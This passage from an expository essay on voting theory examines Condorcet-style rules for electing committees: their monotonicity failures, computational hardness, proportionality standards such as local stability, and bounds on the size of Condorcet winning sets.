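Several of these rules can leave out a candidate who beats every other candidate. In an example that Kamwa takes from Ratliff, 33 voters fill three seats. Candidate a beats b, c and d by 17 to 16 each. Among the other three, b beats c and c beats d, both by 22 to 11, and d beats b by 21 to 12. Any committee that includes a must leave out one of these three, and that candidate beats one of the committee's members by at least nine votes. The committee {b, c, d} loses only its three contests with a, each by a single vote. The opposition rule and the Dodgson, Kemeny and Young versions all elect it, although all four rules would elect a if there were only one seat.

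The rule that picks the committee with the fewest external defeats always elects the Condorcet winner. If a committee of k members excludes her, all k lose to her. Replacing any member with her removes those k defeats and adds at most k − 1, because only the remaining members can lose to the one who left, so the total falls. Kamwa proves that this rule also never elects a Condorcet loser, and that only one of the other rules, the one that counts removed candidates, has both properties.

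The opposition rule can elect a Condorcet loser even with a single seat. In an example from Bubboloni and colleagues, five of eleven voters rank d first and six rank d last, so d loses to each of a, b and c by 5 to 6. Those three form a cycle in which each loses one contest by 4 to 7. The rule elects d because d's worst defeat is narrower than that of any other candidate.

With more seats, the rule can pass over a whole group of stronger candidates. Kamwa gives this profile:

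| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 7 | aedbc |
| 3 | aecdb |
| 7 | bcdea |
| 4 | cdbea |

Candidates b, c and d each beat both a and e by 11 to 10, so {b, c, d} is the Gehrlein committee for three seats. These three form a cycle, with each majority 14 to 7. There is no Gehrlein committee for two seats. The weakest support for {a, e} is 10. Every other pair includes b, c or d but leaves out the candidate who beats that member 14 to 7, so its weakest support is 7. The opposition rule therefore elects {a, e} for two seats and {b, c, d} for three. Neither a nor e keeps a seat when the committee grows from two to three, and a wins a seat on the smaller committee despite losing to every other candidate.

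The Kemeny version does the same, because {a, e} loses six contests by one vote each, while the best of the other pairs loses one contest by seven. This illustrates Ratliff's results that committees of different sizes can have no members in common, and that members of the Kemeny version's committee can appear anywhere in Kemeny's ranking of the candidates, apart from two very restrictive cases. Here a and e are in the last two places, so taking the top two from that ranking would instead elect two of b, c and d.

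The Dodgson version does not elect {a, e} here, although Kamwa states that it does. {b, c} needs only four swaps, all between b and d, while {a, e} needs six. The claim becomes true if every ballot is counted twice. A tie is then enough for a committee to qualify, so {a, e} still needs six swaps, while {b, c} needs seven. Doubling the ballots therefore moves the seats from the three strongest candidates to the two weakest. Kamwa proves with other profiles that such doubling can change the result under the Dodgson and Young versions but not under the other four rules.

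The principle permits all these outcomes, so a rule that satisfies it still needs a sensible way of handling cycles.

### One changed ballot

If one voter completely changes her ballot, each pairwise count changes by at most one. A committee's opposition score is the smallest of a set of these counts, so it also changes by at most one. The number of contests the committee wins can change by much more.

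Suppose 101 voters fill ten seats from 20 candidates. Fifty-one voters rank the ten members of committee W above the other ten candidates, and 50 rank the other ten above W. Each member of W beats each outsider by 51 to 50, so W wins all 100 contests. If one of its supporters changes sides, W's number of wins falls from 100 to 0, but its lowest vote count in any contest falls only from 51 to 50.

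The other ten candidates are now the Gehrlein committee, so both rules replace the entire winning committee, as the principle requires. The rules differ in how well their scores indicate a close result. A committee whose opposition score is at least three higher than any other's will still win after any single ballot changes, since it can lose at most one point and a rival can gain at most one. No lead in the number of contests won guarantees this, because W had the largest possible lead here and still lost after one ballot changed.

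### Moving a winner up

Voters might expect that ranking a winner higher never hurts that winner. Kamwa distinguishes two versions of this condition. Candidate monotonicity requires that a member of a winning committee who moves up in a voter's ranking still belong to some winning committee. Membership monotonicity requires that the original committee still win.

All six rules fail the second version. If three voters cast the ballots abc, cab and bca, all three two-member committees tie. Suppose the last voter then changes her ballot to cba. Now a and c both beat b by 2 to 1, so {a, c} is the Gehrlein committee and wins alone. {b, c} no longer wins, even though the only change was to move c up on one ballot.

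Any rule that satisfies the principle and treats all voters alike and all candidates alike must fail in this way. Such a rule has to return a three-way tie for the first profile, because shifting the names a, b and c around the cycle gives the same ballots. The principle then determines the result for the second. Scoring rules don't avoid the problem either. Under k-Borda, all three candidates start with 3 points, and after the change c has 4, a has 3 and b has 2. Since c moved up at the expense of b, it seems reasonable that the pair containing both does worse, and I don't consider this much of a drawback.

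A failure is harder to excuse when a member overtakes an outsider. Bubboloni and colleagues show that this can happen under the opposition rule. Seven voters fill two seats:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | dacb |
| 1 | adcb |
| 2 | acdb |
| 2 | bcda |
| 1 | bdca |

Every pair has a weakest support of 3, so all six tie. If the first voter moves a above d, {a, c} becomes the Gehrlein committee with a score of 4. {a, b} stays at 3 because b still has only three votes against both c and d. It therefore no longer wins, although the only change was in favour of its member a against an outsider.

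Rules that add up results over contests avoid this. When a overtakes d, only the contest between them changes. Any benefit goes equally to every committee that includes a and excludes d, and to no other committee, so if one of these committees was winning, it still wins. This argument covers the external-defeats rule and the Kemeny version.

Kamwa finds that all six rules satisfy candidate monotonicity, but for the Dodgson version this is wrong. Dodgson's original rule for one seat already fails it, as an example by Fishburn shows:

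| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 15 | cadb |
| 9 | bdca |
| 9 | abdc |
| 5 | acbd |
| 5 | bacd |

Candidate a loses only to c, by 19 to 24, and needs three swaps to become the Condorcet winner. Candidate c loses only to b, by 20 to 23, and needs two more votes in that contest. No voter ranks b immediately above c, so each of these votes takes two swaps. Candidate a wins because it needs three swaps and c needs four.

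Now suppose the five bacd voters move a to the top, making their ballots abcd. Candidate a is no longer between b and c on these ballots, so c can pass b with a single swap. Candidate c now needs only two swaps, while a still needs three, so c wins. The same failure occurs with two seats if we add a candidate e at the top of every ballot. Any committee without e would need dozens of swaps, so the winning committee changes from {a, e} to {c, e}.

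The six rules also fail reinforcement, as any rule that satisfies the principle must.

### Adding a seat

Committee monotonicity requires that winners keep their seats when the number of seats grows. If a rule can return ties, every winning committee must be part of some winning committee with one more seat and must contain one with one seat fewer. A rule is stable if it elects a weak Gehrlein committee whenever one exists. Barberà and Coelho (2008) proved in *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names* that no stable rule can satisfy committee monotonicity.

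Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, reproduces their proof, which uses a profile whose only weak Gehrlein committees for one, two and three seats are {a}, {a, b} and {c, d, e}. The profile has six ballots: abcde, abdec, abecd, cdeab, decab and ecdab. Candidate a beats b unanimously, while c beats d, d beats e and e beats c, each by 4 to 2. Every contest between the two groups is a 3–3 tie. A committee that includes only some of c, d and e leaves out someone who beats a member, so these three must all win or all lose. A stable rule must therefore elect {a, b} for two seats and replace both with {c, d, e} for three.

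The conflict disappears without the ties, because strict Gehrlein committees are nested, so the strict principle never requires anyone to give up a seat when the committee grows. Aziz and colleagues point out that the rule electing the k candidates with the most pairwise wins satisfies both the strict principle and committee monotonicity, provided it always breaks ties in the same order. With the six ballots above and two seats, this rule elects two of a, c, d and e, because each of them has one win and b has none. This violates the weak version, which requires {a, b}, but not the strict version, which requires no particular committee here.

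According to a theorem of Elkind and colleagues that Grossi also presents, the committee-monotone rules are exactly those that rank the candidates and seat the top k. Such a rule satisfies the strict principle if its ranking always puts the members of each Gehrlein committee above everyone else, as Copeland's and Kemeny's rankings do.

But a rule can violate committee monotonicity even when there are no ties. In the election with 21 voters, no contest was tied, yet the opposition rule chose {a, e} for two seats and {b, c, d} for three. The principle would have allowed any pair for two seats, so the violation came from how the rule treated the cycle.

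Whether this matters depends on what the committee is for. It would be odd for a finalist to lose her place because a prize jury extended its shortlist. This is easier to accept for a parliament, where different numbers of seats may call for a different mix of members. Barberà and Coelho studied lists of k names from which someone else makes the final choice. They examined six procedures that institutions use to draw up such lists and found that none is stable if voters vote sincerely.

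### How hard is it to find the winners?

Counting pairwise wins is fast. With 50 candidates, it means deciding 1,225 contests and then sorting the candidates by their number of wins.

Stable rules are much harder to compute in general. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* notes that all of them are NP-hard. This follows from the result of Aziz and colleagues that deciding whether a weak Gehrlein committee exists is NP-complete. A fast way to find a winning committee under a stable rule would also give a fast way to decide this, by checking whether any outsider beats a member of that committee. If no outsider does, it is a weak Gehrlein committee. If one does, no weak Gehrlein committee exists.

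The external-defeats rule is hard to compute only because of ties, since without them it amounts to counting wins. The opposition rule remains hard even without ties. If an election has an even number n of voters, counting each ballot twice and adding one more ballot makes the total odd, so no contest is tied. In a contest that used to be tied, both candidates now have at least n votes, while a candidate who used to lose has at most n − 1. The committees with a weakest support of at least n are then exactly the weak Gehrlein committees of the original election. A fast method for the opposition rule on tie-free elections would therefore find a weak Gehrlein committee in any election with an even number of voters, and the strict method is enough when the number is odd.

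The Dodgson and Young versions are also hard to compute. Even with one seat, as Kamwa notes, computing a single candidate's score is intractable, because the smallest set of swaps or removals may have to affect several contests at once. Approximation is a partial solution. Sekar and colleagues designed efficient algorithms that find optimal or approximately optimal committees under multi-winner versions of Copeland's rule, Simpson's rule, Ranked Pairs and Schulze. But a committee whose score is close to the best need not be a Gehrlein committee, even when one exists. In an election with 101 voters, a Gehrlein committee may have a weakest support of 51 and another committee 50, so an approximation within 2% could elect either.

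## Is the principle a good standard for a committee?

When a rule elects a Gehrlein committee, no majority prefers a rejected candidate to any of the winners. As Aziz and colleagues point out, each member would be the Condorcet winner if the other members withdrew. A shortlist needs this property if someone else will later pick one person from it, because a majority of the panel will have preferred that person to each applicant left off it. The same argument applies to a prize with several winners.

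For a council or a parliament, the same property can look like a defect.

### When 60% of the voters win every seat

Suppose 100 voters fill five seats from ten candidates, who belong to two camps:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 60 | a1 a2 a3 a4 a5 b1 b2 b3 b4 b5 |
| 40 | b1 b2 b3 b4 b5 a1 a2 a3 a4 a5 |

Every candidate in the first camp beats every candidate in the second by 60 to 40, so the Gehrlein committee is {a1, a2, a3, a4, a5}. If preferences are responsive, this committee is also the Fishburn committee, because 60 voters prefer it to every other committee. Both versions of the principle therefore give the 60 voters all five seats and the other 40 none.

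A much smaller majority would also win every seat. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 1,000 voters elect ten representatives from 20 candidates. Of these voters, 501 rank the candidates in one order and 499 in the reverse order, and the principle gives all ten seats to the ten favourites of the 501. If two of the 501 switched to the reverse order, all ten members would lose their seats.

A rule that violates the principle doesn't necessarily protect a minority. With the 100 ballots above, k-Borda elects {a1, a2, a3, b1, b2}, which matches the sizes of the two camps, but only because the voters agree so closely about the order within each camp. If they were evenly divided about it, every candidate in the first camp would get 500 points and every candidate in the second 400, so k-Borda would also elect the whole first camp. Proportional approval voting, which conflicts with the principle,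 divides the seats 3 to 2 by design if all voters approve their own camp.

Aziz and colleagues reply to the objection that different elections need different standards. For bodies that represent the voters, they propose another extension of Condorcet's idea.

### Local stability

A committee of k members is locally stable unless more than n/(k + 1) of the n voters prefer the same outsider to every member. The threshold makes sense because at most k separate groups can each have more than n/(k + 1) voters, so there are enough seats to give each group one. With a single seat, the threshold is n/2, and the committee is locally stable if no other candidate beats the winner.

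In the election with 100 voters, 100/6 is about 16.7, so 17 voters are enough to object. The majority's committee fails because 40 voters prefer b1 to all its members. A committee is locally stable here exactly when it includes both a1 and b1, since every voter then has their favourite on the committee, and leaving out either candidate would give at least 40 voters reason to object.

Of the 252 possible committees, 56 pass this test. One of them is {a1, b1, b2, b3, b4}, which gives the smaller camp four of the five seats. Local stability thus ensures that large groups have a representative, but not that they get a fair share of the seats. Even when all voters rank the candidates the same way, a committee of the best candidate and the k − 1 worst is locally stable.

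Aziz and colleagues therefore also define full local stability, which lets larger groups demand more seats. A group of more than ℓn/(k + 1) voters can object if each of them prefers some set of ℓ candidates to her ℓ favourite committee members, using the dominance comparison from earlier. The 60 voters exceed the three-seat threshold of 50, and the 40 voters exceed the two-seat threshold of 33.3. The only fully locally stable committee is {a1, a2, a3, b1, b2}. More generally, when voters follow party lines and each party's supporters agree on the order of its candidates, full local stability guarantees every party at least its proportional share of seats, rounded down.

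Sometimes no committee satisfies both Gehrlein's condition and local stability. In the earlier election with three abc voters, four cba voters and two seats, the Gehrlein committee is {b, c}, which includes the middle candidate, b. It is not locally stable, because three voters, more than the threshold of 7/3, prefer a to both members. The only locally stable committee is {a, c}, which has a candidate from each end but not b, even though four of the seven voters prefer b to a.

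### Does a locally stable committee always exist?

When preferences are single-peaked, Aziz and colleagues find such a committee with a simple procedure. They line up the voters from left to right by their favourite candidates and let q be the smallest whole number above n/(k + 1). They then seat the favourites of voters q, 2q, ..., kq and fill any remaining seats with any other candidates. If an outsider stands between two neighbouring members, the only voters who can prefer the outsider to both are those between the two voters whose favourites were seated. There are at most q − 1 of these voters, too few to object. A similar construction works for single-crossing preferences.

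In general, a locally stable committee need not exist. The following election, with three seats, is a shortened version of an example from Aziz and colleagues:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | abxyz |
| 4 | baxyz |
| 2 | xyzab |
| 2 | yzxab |
| 2 | zxyab |

Four voters are enough to object, since 14/4 is 3.5. Four voters rank a first and four rank b first, so both must win seats. If x takes the third seat, the last four voters in the table object because they prefer z to every member. If y takes it, four voters object in favor of x, and if z takes it, four object in favor of y. Yet {a, b, x} is a Gehrlein committee, because the eight voters at the top of the table break the cycle among the other six.

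Local stability is also harder to work with. Checking a given committee is easy, since it only requires counting, for each outsider, the voters who prefer that outsider to every member. But deciding whether any locally stable committee exists is NP-complete, whereas there is a fast method for strict Gehrlein committees. Under full local stability, even checking a given committee is coNP-complete.

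Michael Dummett's proportionality for solid coalitions, an older standard, can always be met because it applies only to groups of voters who share the same favourites. If more than ℓn/(k + 1) voters all rank the same set of candidates above all others, at least ℓ of those candidates must win, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ. For the 60 and 40 voters, this guarantees a 3–2 split even if the voters in each camp disagree about the order of its candidates.

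The single transferable vote satisfies Dummett's condition, but a candidate who wins a seat under it may lose that seat when the committee grows. In *Committee Monotonic Proportional Representation*, Aziz, Lederer and Ritossa (2024) constructed the first known rule that satisfies the condition and under which winners always keep their seats as the committee grows. A proportional method can therefore have this property, which is one of the main attractions of Gehrlein committees for shortlists.

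### Condorcet winning sets

Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine proposed another extension of Condorcet's idea in 2011. A set of candidates is a Condorcet winning set if, for each outsider, more than half of the voters prefer at least one member, not necessarily the same one, to that outsider.

With the ballots xyz, yzx and zxy, no pair is a Gehrlein committee, and no pair is a Fishburn committee if preferences are responsive. But every pair is a Condorcet winning set. For example, {x, y} is one because only the zxy voter prefers z to both x and y.

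A Gehrlein committee is always a Condorcet winning set, because each member on its own beats every outsider. Fishburn's definition compares committees with each other, whereas to test for a Condorcet winning set, voters compare the committee with one outsider at a time and judge it only by their favourite member.

A Condorcet winning set remains one when members are added, so the condition is weak for large committees. In the election with 100 voters, a1 alone is a Condorcet winning set, so every committee that includes a1 is one too, whether its other members come from the first camp or the second. This is why Aziz and colleagues lower the threshold for objections from n/2 to n/(k + 1) when they define local stability.

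### How large does a Condorcet winning set have to be?

Two members are not always enough, as Elkind, Lang and Saffidine showed by combining two cycles. Suppose there are 15 candidates in three teams of five, A, B and C. Each voter ranks the teams in the order ABC, BCA or CAB. Within each team, she follows a fixed circular order, starting at any of the five places but using the same starting place for every team. There are 15 voters, one for each combination of team order and starting place.

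If both members of a pair come from the same team, ten of the 15 voters prefer everyone in one of the other teams to both of them. If they come from different teams, such as A and B, the candidate just before the A member in team A's circular order ranks above that member on four fifths of the ballots, whatever the order of the teams. Ten voters rank team A above team B, and four fifths of those ten also rank this candidate above the A member, so 8 of the 15 voters prefer her to both members of the pair. The same argument covers the other combinations of teams.

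A simple method gives an upper limit on the committee size needed, but this limit grows with the number of candidates. If there are no ties, some candidate beats at least half of the others. The method seats her, removes everyone she beats and repeats with those who remain. For 1,000 candidates, this gives a committee of at most ten members. For years nobody knew whether some fixed number of members would be enough for any number of candidates.

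Charikar, Lassota and colleagues proved in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) that six candidates are always enough to form a Condorcet winning set. They credit a 2020 paper by Jiang, Munagala and Wang with implying a limit of 32. Their proof uses a game in which a defender picks a committee, while an attacker picks a rival candidate and a fixed share of the voters. The defender's loss is the number of those voters who prefer the rival to every committee member. The theory of such games shows that the defender can pick committees at random in a way that limits the expected loss against every attack. These committees do well enough on average that at least one of them must be a Condorcet winning set.

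*A few good choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced the number to five. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) gives a short version of the proof, which starts with a lottery over the candidates and a threshold t between 0 and 1. In the proof, a voter rates a candidate highly if the chance that she prefers this candidate to one drawn from the lottery is greater than t.

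- A fixed-point theorem shows that, for some lottery, no candidate gets a high rating from more than a share 1 − t of the voters.
- Now draw k candidates from this lottery. Call a draw good for a voter if she rates everyone she likes better than that candidate highly. Each draw is good for her with probability at least 1 − t, so the chance that none of the k draws is good for her is at most t^k. Some committee must therefore lack a good member for at most a share t^k of the voters.
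- A voter who prefers an outsider to this whole committee either has no good member on it or rates the outsider highly. The share of such voters is at most 1 − t + t^k.

With five members and t about 0.67, this share is 46.5%, which is less than half. With four members, the share is at least about 52.8% for every t, so the argument does not quite work.

The next table shows what share of the voters may prefer some outsider to the whole committee, even with the best committee of that size. The last column comes from *MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026), which computes exact worst cases that hold for any number of voters.

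| Members | Proven upper limit | Known elections come arbitrarily close to | Worst case with six candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33.3% | 16.7% |

The figures in the third column are 2/(k + 1). Mathematicians conjecture that three members always suffice. That would leave no margin, because the share for three members can be arbitrarily close to one half in some elections. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that three are enough with up to eight candidates. According to *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026), four are enough if voters and candidates are points in a plane and voters prefer closer candidates. Colinot and Newman (2026) confirm in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* that five is still the best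 proven limit for elections in general. They also restate the question as an equivalent one about networks of arrows, which may offer another way to answer it.

These results depend on letting each voter choose which member to compare with the outsider. Song and colleagues note that if a majority of voters had to prefer the same member to the outsider, no fixed number of members would always be enough.

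### Between majority rule and proportionality

Song and colleagues also object that a voter's favourite member is a poor standard for judging a large committee. When a conference accepts 20 papers, someone whose paper was rejected learns little from hearing that it was worse than the best one. They propose comparing each outsider with each voter's t-th favourite member instead. They show that a large committee can always be chosen so that, for each outsider, at least half of the voters prefer close to half of the members to her. No general guarantee can be much stronger. Gehrlein's condition requires every member to beat every outsider in a majority vote, which helps to explain why it so often can't be met.

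Scriven and Kohli (2026), in *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots*, classify several of these standards by how many voters it takes to object and how much of the committee those voters must all rank below the same outsider. If half of the voters can object because they all prefer the outsider to a single member, the result is Gehrlein's condition. If they must prefer the outsider to every member, the result is essentially a Condorcet winning set. Local stability has the same requirement but lets a smaller group object.

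An intermediate standard lets half of the voters object to a committee if they all prefer the outsider to the same majority of its members. In the election with 100 voters, a committee meets this standard exactly when it includes a1, a2 and a3. The larger camp is then sure of three seats, and the other two can go to anyone. But if the camps were of equal size, each could insist on three of the five seats, so no committee would pass.

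Scriven and Kohli relate such standards to the "majority jackpot" systems of San Marino, Armenia and some Italian elections, which guarantee one party a majority of the seats. Supporters of these systems argue that strict proportionality can lead to unstable governments and frequent elections. They accept that the principle favors the majority, but fault it for leaving no seats for anyone else.

### Members whom most voters rank in the lower half

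A different objection is that a Gehrlein committee may consist of people whom most voters don't much like. Diss and Mahajne (2019), in *Social Acceptability of Condorcet Committees*, call a candidate socially acceptable if at least as many voters rank her in the top half of their ballots as in the bottom half. They give this example with nine voters and two seats:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | abcd |
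| 2 | cbad |
| 1 | cdab |
| 1 | bdac |
| 1 | cabd |
| 1 | adcb |
| 1 | bdca |

Candidates a and c each beat b by 5 to 4 and d by 6 to 3, so {a, c} is the Gehrlein committee. But five of the nine voters rank candidate a third or fourth, and five rank candidate c third or fourth.

Diss and Mahajne mistakenly describe {b, d} as an acceptable alternative. Five voters also rank d in the bottom half, which leaves b as the only acceptable candidate, so every pair includes at least one unacceptable candidate. A better example is the earlier five-voter election in which Bloc elected {c, d} instead of the Gehrlein committee {a, b}. Three of the five voters rank a in the bottom half and three rank b there, while c and d are both acceptable. Even so, four of the five voters prefer {a, b} to {c, d} under any responsive extension. Judging candidates by halves of the ballot ignores the difference between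 first and second place, as Bloc does with two seats and four candidates, so it provides only weak evidence that the voters would be unhappy with {a, b}.

The problem can't arise for small committees if preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the number of candidates is even and the committee has at most half of them. The pairing argument used earlier for Bloc shows that each member of a Gehrlein committee beats an outsider half the line away, and that each voter has exactly one of the two in her top half. The member is therefore in the top half of most ballots. Diss and Mahajne prove the result for an odd number of candidates too, and for single-caved preferences, where voters like candidates more the further they are from a least favourite point, as people might when choosing where to build a prison. The problem can still arise with single-crossing preferences.

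With larger committees, some unacceptable members are unavoidable. If all the voters rank the candidates abcd and there are three seats, c must win one even though they all rank her in the bottom half. Diss and Mahajne find that under the impartial anonymous culture, with six candidates and four seats, about 80% of Gehrlein committees have at least one unacceptable member. This figure should count less against the principle because the average candidate is in the top half of exactly half the ballots, and electing four of six usually means electing someone close to average.

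Large majorities also rule the problem out. With four candidates and two seats, Diss and Mahajne show that at least one member is acceptable if every member beats every outsider with more than three quarters of the votes. They require seven eighths to guarantee that both members are acceptable, but three quarters is enough for that too. A member who beats both outsiders by such majorities ranks above more than one and a half outsiders per ballot on average. She can rank above at most two on a ballot that places her in the top half, and at most one on a ballot that places her in the bottom half, so she must be in the top half of more than half the ballots.

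### Members who complement or duplicate one another

Comparing candidates one at a time also ignores how they fit together. Suppose a panel is appointing two of three applicants, and every member ranks a first, b second and c third. Then {a, b} is the Gehrlein committee, because every member prefers both a and b to c. But if a and b are statisticians and c is a historian, every member may prefer the committee {a, c}, which covers two subjects, even though they all rank b above c individually.

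Fishburn's version of the principle avoids this problem. If the whole panel prefers {a, c} to the other two pairs, then {a, c} is the Fishburn committee, and a rule that satisfies this version must elect it. But a ranking of candidates doesn't record such preferences. Any responsive extension of an abc ballot puts {a, b} first, even if the voter prefers {a, c}.

The panel could rank the committees directly. That is easy with three committees, but ten candidates and three seats give 120 possible committees. If voters may rank the committees in any order, the election becomes a single-winner election with the committees as candidates. The impossibility result for one seat then applies, so no total score rule can guarantee that the committee the majorities prefer will win.
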